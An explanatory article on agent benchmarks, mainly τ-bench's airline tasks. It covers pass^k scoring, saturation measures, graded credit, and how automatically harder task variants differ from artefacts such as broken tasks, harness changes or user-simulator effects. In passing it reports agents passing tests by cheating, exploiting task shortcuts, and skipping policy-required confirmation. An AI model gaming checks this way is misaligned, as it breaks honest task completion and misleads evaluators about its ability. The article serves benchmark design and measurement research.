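# Automatically making agent benchmarks harder over successive rounds, and telling real difficulty gains from artefacts

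## What an agent benchmark measures and what makes a task harder

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It takes an action, such as looking up a record, changing a booking or running a program, then reads the result and picks its next step. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for agents, each with an automatic check. The headline score is usually the share of tasks completed. Developers use these scores to compare models and decide which to deploy.

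Hand-written benchmarks are expensive to make and go out of date quickly (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025, *Automating Benchmark Design*), so several groups now use programs to write harder tasks. Such a program typically starts from an existing task (a seed task), derives a new one from it (a variant), checks the variant and scores some models on it. One pass through these steps is a round, and the variants from one round can be the seed tasks for the next. Scores may drop from round to round because the tasks got harder, but they also drop when a task is broken or the grading becomes stricter. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what goes into a score.

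### The parts of a task

Much of this work builds on τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark of simulated customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set it in an online shop and an airline. Each task there has the same parts:

- an initial database, which for the airline holds users, flights and reservations;
- tools, meaning functions that read or write the database (the airline has thirteen, six of which write);
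- a policy, the written rules that the agent has to follow;
- a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer;
- an instruction that tells the user simulator who it is and what it wants, and that the agent never sees;
- a reference solution, the stored list of database changes that a correct agent would make;
- a verifier, the program that decides whether the attempt succeeded.

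The customer opens with a request. The agent sends messages and calls tools until the user simulator ends the conversation. The verifier then compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces. This comparison does not depend on the wording of the conversation or the number of look-ups. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer certain facts, such as a refund amount, and the verifier searches the agent's messages for them. The result is 1 or 0. This scoring works only if the instruction and the policy together leave exactly one acceptable final database.

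In a constructed example under τ-bench's airline rules, Ana Ortiz, a regular member, holds a $120 one-way economy ticket from New York to Seattle, leaving at 06:00 on 20 May. Her instruction is to ask for a direct flight on the same day that leaves after noon, and to pay any fare difference with her Visa card. The database contains one such flight, at 14:00, with five economy seats at $140. The agent has to get her user ID and reservation number, read the reservation, search for direct flights and check the policy, which forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but allows them on hers. Then it must state the change, get a yes, and call the tool that updates a reservation's flights, naming the 14:00 flight and the Visa card. The reference solution is that single call. An agent fails if it books a one-stop flight or announces the change without making the call. It can search three times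 before making the correct call and still pass.

The check can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by skipping the confirmation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the opposite error in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one.

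### One run, or several in a row

Language models can behave differently from run to run, so a single attempt gives little information about a task. Three measures are common. Pass^1 is the chance that one run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits work where someone can discard bad attempts. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k runs succeed, which suits customer service because every customer gets one attempt.

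Take a task that an agent passes 90% of the time. Pass^1 is 0.9. Pass^3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. Pass@3 is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.999. In practice nobody knows the true 90%, only that c out of n runs succeeded, and the unbiased estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. With nine passes in ten runs and k = 3 it gives 84/120, or 0.70. Simply cubing 9/10 overstates reliability on average.

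Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, it depends on how failures are spread among them as well as on the overall pass rate. If every task in a benchmark has a 90% pass rate, pass^3 for the whole benchmark is 73%. If nine tasks in ten always pass and the tenth never does, pass^1 and pass^3 are both 90%. The original τ-bench results from 2024 lie between these extremes. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run and about 25% on eight runs in a row. If every task had a 61% chance of passing on each independent run, the second figure would have been 2%. GPT-4o therefore passed some tasks reliably and almost always failed others.

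### Saturation and the two kinds of difficulty

A benchmark is saturated when the models being compared pass nearly every task, so the score no longer separates them. The τ-bench airline set has fifty tasks, each worth two percentage points. If one model fails two tasks and another fails three, their ranking depends on a single task. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports scores as high as 0.94 on a corrected version of the τ²-bench tasks, though it takes a separate measurement to tell whether a high score means the tasks no longer separate the models. Harder tasks help only if they separate the models again, since a set that every model fails can't rank them either.

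Keren and colleagues separate two sources of difficulty. Structural difficulty comes from the number of actions a task requires, whether they write to the database or only read it, and how they depend on one another. Interaction difficulty comes from anything that obscures those actions, such as an ambiguous request, misleading records or an uncooperative user.

Ana's task can grow in either way. Suppose she also wants to check two bags, as long as the whole change costs her less than $100. A regular member in economy gets one free bag and pays $50 for the second, and the agent has to work out this fee because the tool doesn't. The addition is structural because the agent needs the fare difference before it can decide about the bags, and it has to make a second write. Yao and colleagues found early evidence that such additions make tasks harder. In τ-bench's retail domain, success fell as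 the number of required database writes rose.

Interaction difficulty can increase while the reference solution stays at one call. For example, the task could add a direct flight at 13:00 with no economy seats left, and Ana could give the wrong travel date at first or demand a refund that the policy rules out. The required change to the database is the same as before, but it is less clear how to reach it.

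Interaction difficulty becomes a defect when the agent has no way to find out what the task requires. A wrong date is fair because the agent can find the right one in the reservation. But suppose that Ana has two cards and her instruction names neither. When the agent asks which to use, the user simulator picks one, perhaps a different one on each run, while the reference solution contains only the Visa. If the simulator picks the other card, the agent fails however skilled it is. τ-bench had this problem with unstated payment methods, and its team rewrote instructions until they could find no ambiguity left.

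### Three things behind every score

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c is the software around it and j is the scorer. For a benchmark whose tasks change from round to round it helps to regroup the terms as

score = S(model, task, evaluation method)

where the evaluation method is everything apart from the task itself that turns an attempt into a number. It includes the harness (the software that passes the model its observations, runs its tool calls and enforces limits), the verifier, the language model in the user's role, the budgets and the metric. A comparison isolates the tasks only when the model and the evaluation method both stay fixed.

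Changing only the user simulator can change scores substantially. Keren and colleagues ran the same agents on the same tasks with two different models playing the customer. On the original retail tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer and 0.69 with GPT-5.2 as the customer, a fall of 23 points. Replacing the original tasks with harder ones, with GPT-5.2 still playing the customer, lowered its score by only another 8 points. On the harder airline tasks, the choice of customer changed which agent did better. GPT-5.2 led Gemini-3-Flash by 0.49 to 0.34 with one customer and trailed it by 0.34 to 0.56 with the other. There were only fifty tasks, so the scores are noisy, but noise probably doesn't explain all of the 37-point change in the gap between the two agents.

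Harnesses also distort scores. Zhang and colleagues found that switching among τ-bench's own four harnesses moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the harness around one model shifted its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model inside a fixed harness shifted the score by 5 to 6. Hardware matters too, and Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between runs with the most and least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

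The most extreme case is ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark that Zhang and colleagues audited after its release. Its harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the final answer, and its scorer checked the answer's format but not whether the data were correct. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the team made the model responsible for the harness's steps and graded the records for correctness, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored between 0 and 0.974. The new scores are surely a better measurement, but they are not evidence that the underlying data problems became harder, because those problems had not changed.

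In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks, and estimated an 84% probability that task-by-task results vary more with the harness than with the model. Changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves while barely changing the total. This is a risk for anyone who selects tasks by their failure rate. A difficulty ratchet, for example, keeps a new task variant only if it is valid and measurably harder than the one it replaces. If it runs under a single harness, it may collect tasks that agents fail because of that harness.

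A difficulty artefact is a fall in scores that does not come from a greater demand on the ability under test. The main kinds, with Ana's task as the example where it helps:

- A broken task has no reachable solution, as when the 14:00 flight has no economy seats.
- An underspecified task has several right outcomes and a verifier that accepts one of them, as with the two cards.
- A stricter or mistaken verifier fails work that deserved to pass, for instance by insisting on one phrasing of the fare difference.
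- A different user simulator may volunteer less than the old one did, or forget half of its instruction.
- A different harness or a tighter budget can cut off an agent that would have finished (τ-bench stopped its agents after 30 actions).
- A change of metric from pass^1 to pass^3 turns 90% into 73% on identical behaviour.
- Selection does it too, because keeping the variants that models happened to fail collects bad luck along with difficulty.
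- Chance alone gives a fifty-task benchmark, run once at a true pass rate of 90%, a standard error of about four points.
- An off-target demand, such as ten pages of irrelevant policy text, can lower scores while the booking work stays as easy as before.

A score of zero deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken.

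### Where the idea came from

The idea of letting a program set the difficulty predates language-model agents. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one program to design mazes in which another would learn to navigate. If the maze-builder were rewarded for the learner's failures, it could succeed by making the goal unreachable. Their method, PAIRED, instead rewards it for the gap between two agents' scores, so it gets nothing for an impossible maze, which both agents fail. PAIRED was meant for training, whereas *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) applied automatic rewriting to tests, using GPT-4 to alter question-answering items in six ways. For example, one question asks how much Janet makes each day from selling duck eggs. The answer is $18, and the harder version asks how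 many days she needs to save $100. Adding reasoning steps lowered the models' scores most, while paraphrases and irrelevant sentences had little effect. The results also included artefacts. The team had first removed every item that GPT-4 got wrong, so its score started at 100% and could only fall. When some of the new questions had two answer options, ChatGPT fell below ChatGLM, which it had previously beaten. The team attributed this to ChatGPT's tendency to choose option A.

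Question-answering items are fairly easy to rewrite because they have so few parts. The item about Janet's eggs needs only a changed question and a new answer. In an agent task, the environment responds to what the agent does, and the parts depend on each other. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such environments with fixed datasets at length. If the decoy flight at 13:00 had a single free economy seat, Ana's request would have two right answers, so the instruction would need a preference between them, and the reference solution might need a different flight. Keren and colleagues describe even one new task as demanding to write because it needs an instruction, a database, a sequence of tool calls and a check that the target state is consistent and reachable. People wrote and checked all the τ-bench retail tasks by hand, and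 the team ran each one more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with low success rates. Even so, in a sample of 40 failed GPT-4o runs, 4 traced back to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction.

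## Deciding whether the tasks or the scoring have run out

Before writing harder tasks, it helps to check whether the existing ones still distinguish between the models. If they don't, the cause may be the tasks or the way the benchmark scores them.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the spread of the top scores with the uncertainty in them. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best (both as fractions) and n the number of test items, their saturation index is

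S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

An index near 1 means the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. SE is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index S is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points and S is 0.22. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they call high, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more, which they call very high.

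The team divided by √n in the standard error, where the usual formula divides by n, so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the results. With n, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, and only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stay in their original category, although their ranking stays much the same. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring any one of them finished, and the figure of 29 is uncertain.

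A benchmark can also have a high index when models haven't mastered its tasks. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, but its top models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for this situation, in which the top models are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. Noise, faulty items or a limitation shared by current models can cause it. If the cause is a shared limitation, stagnation may end when better models arrive, as Akhtar and Reuel (2026) note in their conference slides about the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Harder tasks are an odd remedy for stagnation, since the models already fail many of the existing ones.

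Per-task results show more than the index does. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 real issues in open-source software. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, which leaves 164 that can separate them. Among the top thirty, none of the 29 pairs of agents adjacent in the ranking differed significantly. Dropping tasks that the leaders all passed or all failed widened the spread in scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no adjacent pair differed significantly. A paired test uses only the tasks on which two agents disagree, so the dropped tasks had never affected the result.

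The same arithmetic shows that new tasks help mainly when they produce disagreements that favour one agent. Suppose two agents disagree on 54 of 500 tasks, and one wins 28 of those and the other 26. The benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind for that lead to be statistically significant. If the split were about 32 to 22, around 900 would be enough.

A fifty-task benchmark that fails to separate models may simply have too few tasks. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that two models tested on separate samples of fifty tasks must differ by about 23 points for the test to detect the gap reliably. That figure changes if both models are tested on the same tasks.

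### Two faults of pass/fail scoring

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that much apparent saturation comes from reducing each run to pass or fail. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found two separate faults.

One fault is that a few hundred passes and fails are too few to rank agents with close scores, especially when the verifier makes mistakes. Agents next to each other in the SWE-bench Verified ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, and the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Correcting these verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already noise. The correction did help at the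 top, where the group statistically tied with the leader shrank from 23 agents to 5. Better tests, more tasks and repeated runs all address this fault, but harder tasks with equally weak tests would not.

The other fault is a cap on the score. A run passes once it reaches the reference level, and doing better earns nothing extra. ALE-Bench, for example, consists of 40 programming contests that have no perfect answer, only better or worse scores. The official scores separate the top ten models into three statistically distinct tiers. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs, passing any that matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten fell into a single tier, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant. Crediting only the margin above the median restored all three tiers, while partial credit for runs below it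 made no difference.

Removing the cap on scores helps only if the cap was limiting them. In data from METR, an organisation that times how long tasks take people, under 4% of runs beat the human reference, so there was little extra performance to credit. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the top ten into four tiers, and the finer score separated them into only three.

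Dong and colleagues also tried a higher pass mark, which on ALE-Bench requires no new tasks. When a pass meant matching the contest winner, the ten best recent models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. A graded score separated the models within both groups. This is good evidence against repeatedly raising the pass mark, though it comes from one benchmark and some of the release dates are estimates. It is weaker evidence against harder tasks, because a new version of a benchmark normally brings different tasks as well as a higher pass mark, and the experiment did not simulate the change in tasks.

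### Giving credit beyond a pass

The graded score that Dong and colleagues recommend for positive quantities, such as runtime, is

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't. J is the measured quantity, J_base is a baseline, and J_ref is the level a strong reference solution reaches. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and a run that beats the reference can score up to 3.

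In a made-up example, a database query takes 80 seconds to run. The reference solution cuts this to 20 seconds, which is also the pass mark.

| Agent's result | Pass/fail | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, correct rows | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds, correct rows | 1 | 1 |
| 5 seconds, correct rows | 1 | 2 |
| 1 second, correct rows | 1 | 3 (3.16 before the clip) |
| 1 second, wrong rows | 0 | 0 |

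The logarithm makes every halving of the runtime worth the same, here half a point, whatever the units. With a linear score, a few extreme tasks could decide the result. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks contributed 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the logarithmic one. The clip at 3 limits the effect of tasks whose reference barely improves on the baseline. One task in SWE-fficiency, a code-speedup benchmark, has an expert speedup of only 1.001, and without the clip it would account for a third of the total score.

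Some benchmarks already measure such a quantity but discard it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a task much like the one in the table, whose test times the agent's query, compares the time with a threshold and reports only pass or fail. Dong and colleagues found 18 tasks of this type among the benchmark's 89. They re-ran 13 of them with four models and three attempts per task, changing the tests only to print the measured value. Pass/fail scoring could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a portfolio-optimisation task that all three always passed, Opus's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two. On a task about recovering a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference.

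These gaps on single tasks are convincing, but the overall ranking is less so. The graded score separated only one of the tied pairs, Opus and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when the analysis used only passing runs. Two runs that had passed by cheating the test also stood out in the printed numbers.

### What CORE-Bench still measured

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce a research paper's results from its code and data. After an agent came close to a perfect score, the team read the logs and found errors in 15 tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter either. The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, but the resulting 39-task version was still saturated, with one agent scoring 100% and several scoring 97.4%.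 A separate set of 19 tasks, most of them from disciplines the original had not covered, was also saturated, so new subject matter alone had not made the work harder.

The agents did differ in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and cost about 60% less. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under each of two harnesses, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In repeated runs of five agents, 93% of attempts passed, while the agents' average stated confidence was 32.1%. No agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance.

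The team also ran a small randomised trial in which five researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the benefit, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. However, the five researchers had co-written the study, and there were no verified answers to check their work against.

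All of this helps someone choose an agent, without requiring harder tasks. But cost and reliability on solved tasks don't show which agent could reproduce a more difficult paper. Reading the logs also matters for anyone generating variants, because a fault in a seed task can easily pass into every task derived from it.

### When there is nothing to grade

Graded credit needs a quantity to measure, and many tool-use tasks don't have one. Dong and colleagues looked at 20 tasks from τ²-bench, 30 from SWE-bench Verified and 30 from OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents on desktop software. None of the 80 compared a quantity with a threshold, though samples this small can't rule out a rate of about 10%. In the flight-change example, once Ana is on the 14:00 flight and has paid the difference with her Visa card, no other final database is better. If the task asked for the cheapest acceptable route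 instead, agents that found it would still tie.

Checkpoints are a partial solution. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) scores the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints, and *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, reports the share of a task's requirements that an agent met. Both methods distinguish a run that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress, which helps when most runs fail. But agents that meet every requirement all get full marks, so checkpoints can't separate them.

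A run's transcript contains more information than its outcome. τ-bench has optional checks on actions and communication, but Keren and colleagues note that most tasks leave them out of the main score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether successful transcripts can predict how models will do on harder items. A language model compared pairs of transcripts from correctly solved tasks. Its predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. The method failed when models changed in kind. For example, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The method also requires earlier models whose ability on harder items is already known. Somebody still has to write those items, so the method can only postpone that work.

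### A decision rule

The decision needs per-task results for the models under comparison, from several runs each and with one harness. Someone should first read the failures and a sample of the passes for broken tasks and shortcuts. If a paired test then separates the models that matter, the benchmark can stay as it is. It can also stay, as a check that nothing has got worse, if the tasks are sound and cover everything it was meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues rightly treat that kind of saturation as a success. Otherwise the evidence points to one of four courses:

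- Re-score the old tasks if most runs pass and the passing runs differ, by more than chance, in a quantity that matters to users. The same applies if the open question is about cost or reliability.
- Write new tasks if models pass nearly everything even on repeated runs (pass^k as well as pass^1) and the verifier can only recognise a right final state. Many τ-bench-style tasks will end up here. Leaked tasks need replacing whatever the scores look like, and *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) counts contamination among its grounds for retiring a benchmark.
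- Do both if only some of the saturated tasks have a quantity to grade, as in Terminal-Bench, or if the ability of interest lies beyond the old tasks and the new ones can have a graded score from the start. Re-scoring stored runs of the old tasks first keeps the effect of the new scoring apart from the effect of the new tasks.
- Hold off on harder tasks if the top models tie well below the ceiling, as on SWE-bench Verified, where the top ten average 77%. Stronger tests, more runs and additional tasks on which the models disagree are better uses of the effort.

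## Choosing changes that add work rather than words

Language models can produce thousands of new tasks by rewriting old ones, but many of the rewrites leave the agent with the same work. It helps to ask what new decision each edit requires of the agent. The table applies nine kinds of edit to Ana's task, in which the agent moves her to a direct flight after noon and charges her Visa card.

| What changes | In Ana's task | New decision for the agent |
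|---|---|---|
| Wording | She asks to "push the flight back" to "any time past twelve" | None |
| Quantity | She wants the same change on three separate reservations | None, though there are three chances to slip |
| Dependent steps | She wants two checked bags if the whole change stays within a budget, and otherwise one | Whether the second bag fits the budget |
| Hidden information | She wants to pay with the card she used for her previous trip | Which trip that was, and which card paid for it |
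| Conflicting information | She gives the date as 21 May, but the reservation has 20 May | Which date is right |
| Misleading records | The search also returns a 13:00 flight with no economy seats | Whether that flight is usable |
| User behaviour | She demands a refund that the policy rules out | How to refuse and still finish the change |
| Policy constraints | Her ticket is basic economy | Whether the policy allows the change at all |
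| Tools | The search tool stops listing free seats, and a separate tool lists them | Whether to look up seats before offering a flight |

A new decision affects the score only if a wrong choice leads to a wrong final database. Ana's fare difference is $20 and her second bag costs $50, so with a budget of $100 she can have both bags, and an agent that ignores the budget still passes. With a budget of $60, that agent adds a bag she can't afford and fails, but an agent that always picks the cheaper option passes. A generator can rule out both shortcuts by producing the two versions as a pair and giving credit only to agents that pass both.

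Policy edits have a similar weakness. If Ana's ticket is basic economy, the database should stay unchanged, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates command-line tasks for training agents and requires every test to fail before the agent acts. A task whose right answer is a refusal can't meet that requirement, so it needs a matching version in which the policy permits the change.

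### When more of the same is harder

Rewording rarely makes a task harder because it changes only how the agent reads the request. Once the agent understands what Ana wants, it makes the same tool calls under the same rules. This fits the finding in *Benchmark Self-Evolving* that paraphrases had a small effect.

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* that simple rewriting rules work poorly for agent tasks. Changing a keyword may break a task without making it more complex. For example, if a program replaces "Seattle" with "Portland" in Ana's instruction, her request no longer matches her reservation, and the database may contain no suitable flight. The paper also argues that asking for three flights instead of one often just adds repetition. Its own method, TRACE, has agents find new tasks by exploring.

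It is less clear whether repetition makes a task harder. Shen and colleagues tell their task-writing model that copying 10 files instead of 3 is "not harder, just more". But in the same instructions, they also list larger scale (more files, services or data) as a way to make a task harder.

Both can be right, depending on whether one action covers all the items. A single shell command copies ten files as easily as three. The same is true of some spreadsheet tasks that *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses to train agents. In one version, the agent fills the blank cells in a single column. Another version extends this to four columns, which the same operation can handle.

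Flight changes are different because the airline's tool updates one reservation per call, so the agent has to search, get the user's confirmation and write the change for each one. If each change succeeds 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three succeed 73% of the time, and all ten would succeed 35% of the time. Someone with ten reservations to change would care about that, so repetition can be a real demand. But under these assumptions the three-reservation task adds nothing to what pass^3 already measures on the original task, and stored runs may be enough to calculate pass^3.

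This gives a way to test a longer task. Multiply the success rates of its parts, measured separately, and compare the product with the success rate of the whole:

- If the whole task succeeds about as often as the product predicts, the drop comes from more chances to fail.
- If it succeeds less often, the length itself causes trouble. The agent may be mixing up reservation numbers or losing track of what it has done.
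- If it succeeds more often, the parts share their causes of failure. An agent that understands the fare rule once will probably apply it correctly three times.

The comparison needs a generous limit on actions. Under τ-bench's limit of 30, an agent that needs eight actions per change couldn't finish four changes, however well it worked.

A generator can also turn repetition into a planning problem. Suppose Ana's three changes would cost $40, $20 and $25, and she wants to make as many as possible for $50. The right answer is to make the second and third, for $45. An agent that works through the list in order spends $40 on the first and can't afford another. The task has the same number of reservations as before, but the choice about each one depends on the others.

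### Instructions for making tasks harder

Shen and colleagues give their task-writing model several other rules. A harder version must:

- need at least five distinct, non-trivial steps;
- stay with the same technology;
- avoid artificial restrictions, such as allowing exactly four commands.

One example takes a file-copying task and adds integrity checks and a rollback if something fails. This adds decisions, because the agent has to detect a bad copy and restore the earlier state. When the model writes several harder versions of a task, each has to be harder in a different way.

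These rules are sensible, but they worked only some of the time. Across 143 tasks that the model rewrote to be harder, the median share of tests passed by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 83% to 69%. Only 60% of the rewritten tasks had a lower pass rate than their originals, and even that may overstate the method's success. The team chose tasks on which Qwen3-8B had done well, and some of those results were presumably lucky, so a second measurement would tend to be lower even without a rewrite. The rewritten tasks also have their own tests, so the two medians aren't strictly comparable.

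Rewriting tasks to be easier worked better, with scores rising on 77% of 505 tasks. The same selection effect contributed to this result, since those tasks had started with very low scores. Anyone using a model to make tasks harder should measure the difficulty of each variant instead of assuming the instructions worked.

### Lower scores without more work

An edit can also lower scores a lot without changing the underlying problem. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) used an evolutionary search to complicate the programs in four coding benchmarks while keeping their behaviour the same. On the complicated programs, thirteen models performed 35.2% worse on average at predicting inputs and outputs, translating code and repairing bugs.

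One of the original programs trims a piece of text and capitalises its last letter. The rewritten version renames the variables, moves an operation into a separate file and runs that operation in its own thread. It also calls a statistical test and a shuffling function but never uses their results.

It's hard to say how much of the drop reflects harder work. Following a value through another file and a thread is part of reading real software, and Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary coding benchmarks contain too little of this. They support this by showing that models repair bugs about as well in the rewritten programs as in SWE-bench, but two benchmarks can produce similar scores for different reasons. The unused statistical test also adds text that a careful reader can ignore. The average drop was 17% for models fine-tuned on examples of rewritten code, which suggests that unfamiliarity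 with the style caused part of the original drop.

These were coding exercises rather than tool-use tasks, but a generator could easily make a similar change to the airline tasks, such as giving the database fields obscure names. An agent that then fails Ana's task has a weakness that could matter in practice, but this kind of failure belongs in a separate robustness score.

Removing hints is riskier because the agent may then have to guess what the task requires. Wang and colleagues adjust their training tasks as the agent learns. When the agent succeeds on more than 80% of its attempts at a task, a language model uses a summary of the agent's mistakes to propose a harder version. For desktop tasks, it can remove hints and make the instruction "more ambiguous". The new version replaces the old one only if the agent's success rate falls but stays above 20%.

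The 20% floor excludes impossible tasks but still allows ones that depend on luck. Suppose an agent passes Ana's original task 90% of the time, and a rewritten instruction no longer mentions the Visa card, which recreates the earlier problem of the two cards. If the user simulator picks a card at random, the agent's success rate falls to 45%. This satisfies the rule, although the booking is no harder. Wang and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to preserve the task's essential meaning, but we can't tell from a success rate whether it did. The problem is more serious in a benchmark than in training, where a few noisy tasks may do little harm.

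For ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the same team uses a safer edit. The model swaps the target for a rarer object, after checking that the new object can still go in the required place. The agent has to search longer, but the game still contains everything the agent needs.

Likewise, a generator should remove a hint only if it can name the record, rule or question to the user that recovers the missing information. For example, Ana's opening request can omit the Visa card if the user simulator still names it when asked. Since the agent can find out which card to use by asking, one that simply charges the first card on file may fail through its own carelessness.

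Information can go missing from a task's instruction without anyone removing it on purpose. Shen and colleagues describe a generated task in which the agent had to archive some folders and write a report as structured data. The instruction described the report's contents in ordinary words, but the tests required exact labels, such as "archived_successfully" for one of the counts. In all five runs, GPT-5.4 chose other reasonable labels and failed the same two tests. The reference solution passed because the model that wrote it had also written the tests.

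### Do these factors predict scores?

So far the case for adding decisions rests mostly on reasoning about individual tasks. Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, provide some broader evidence. Their benchmark has 134 tasks for personal assistants, set in simulated email, calendar and other services. The team labelled each task with any of six complexity factors that applied:

- the agent has to coordinate several services;
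- the starting data are corrupted, inconsistent or incomplete;
- the user leaves part of the goal unstated;
- the agent has to keep stored knowledge up to date;
- the environment changes during the task;
- the agent has to check that its result still holds after a change.

Several of these match rows in the table above, but a change during the task is a new kind of edit. In Ana's case, the last economy seat on the 14:00 flight could sell while she is deciding. The agent would have to notice that the booking had failed and search again, and the task would need a second acceptable flight. Long and colleagues also suggest extending τ-bench's airline tasks with evidence from emails and calendars. Instead of asking for a flight after noon, Ana could ask for one she can catch after her last meeting, and the agent would have to check her calendar to see when that meeting ends.

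The team then measured how much of the variation in scores between tasks each set of labels explained. For strong models, the subject area, such as coding or daily life, explained 9.6% of the variance, and the complexity factors explained 18.6%. For mid-range models, the figures were 12.9% and 21.1%. For weak models, subject area explained more than complexity, at 17.7% and 16.1%, according to 机器之心's *AI Agent为什么总是不稳定？* (2026), a Chinese article about the benchmark.

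For strong models, then, moving a task to a new subject probably adds less difficulty than changing what the agent has to coordinate or infer. The reversal among weak models is also plausible, since an agent that can't use a calendar will fail even simple calendar tasks. A team should therefore choose edits to suit its target panel, the models whose results determine which variants it keeps.

This evidence is limited because the complexity factors leave more than 80% of the variance unexplained, even for strong models. The labels also weren't assigned at random, so tasks that need several services may differ in other ways, such as length. The comparison with subject areas also depends on how the analysis used the labels. Six factors can combine in up to 64 ways, and if each combination counted as its own category, they would explain more variance than ten subject areas by chance alone. The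 result is more convincing if the analysis treated the six factors separately. A stronger test would add one factor to a seed task, keep everything else the same and compare scores on the two versions.

### Changing the tools

Tool edits can leave the user's request completely unchanged. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, collected 123 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They wrote 201 tasks for these servers, then had a language model modify the tools over five rounds while the tasks stayed the same. It could choose from 11 operators:

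- four add, replace, delete or combine tools;
- four change a tool's parameters, by adding options, altering constraints, removing parameters or restructuring the interface;
- three rewrite the descriptions of tools, parameters or both.

A second language model graded the agents' work from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 with the original tools to 6.24 after five rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. Qwen3.5-9B's score stayed at about 3.4, probably because it was already failing most of the tasks.

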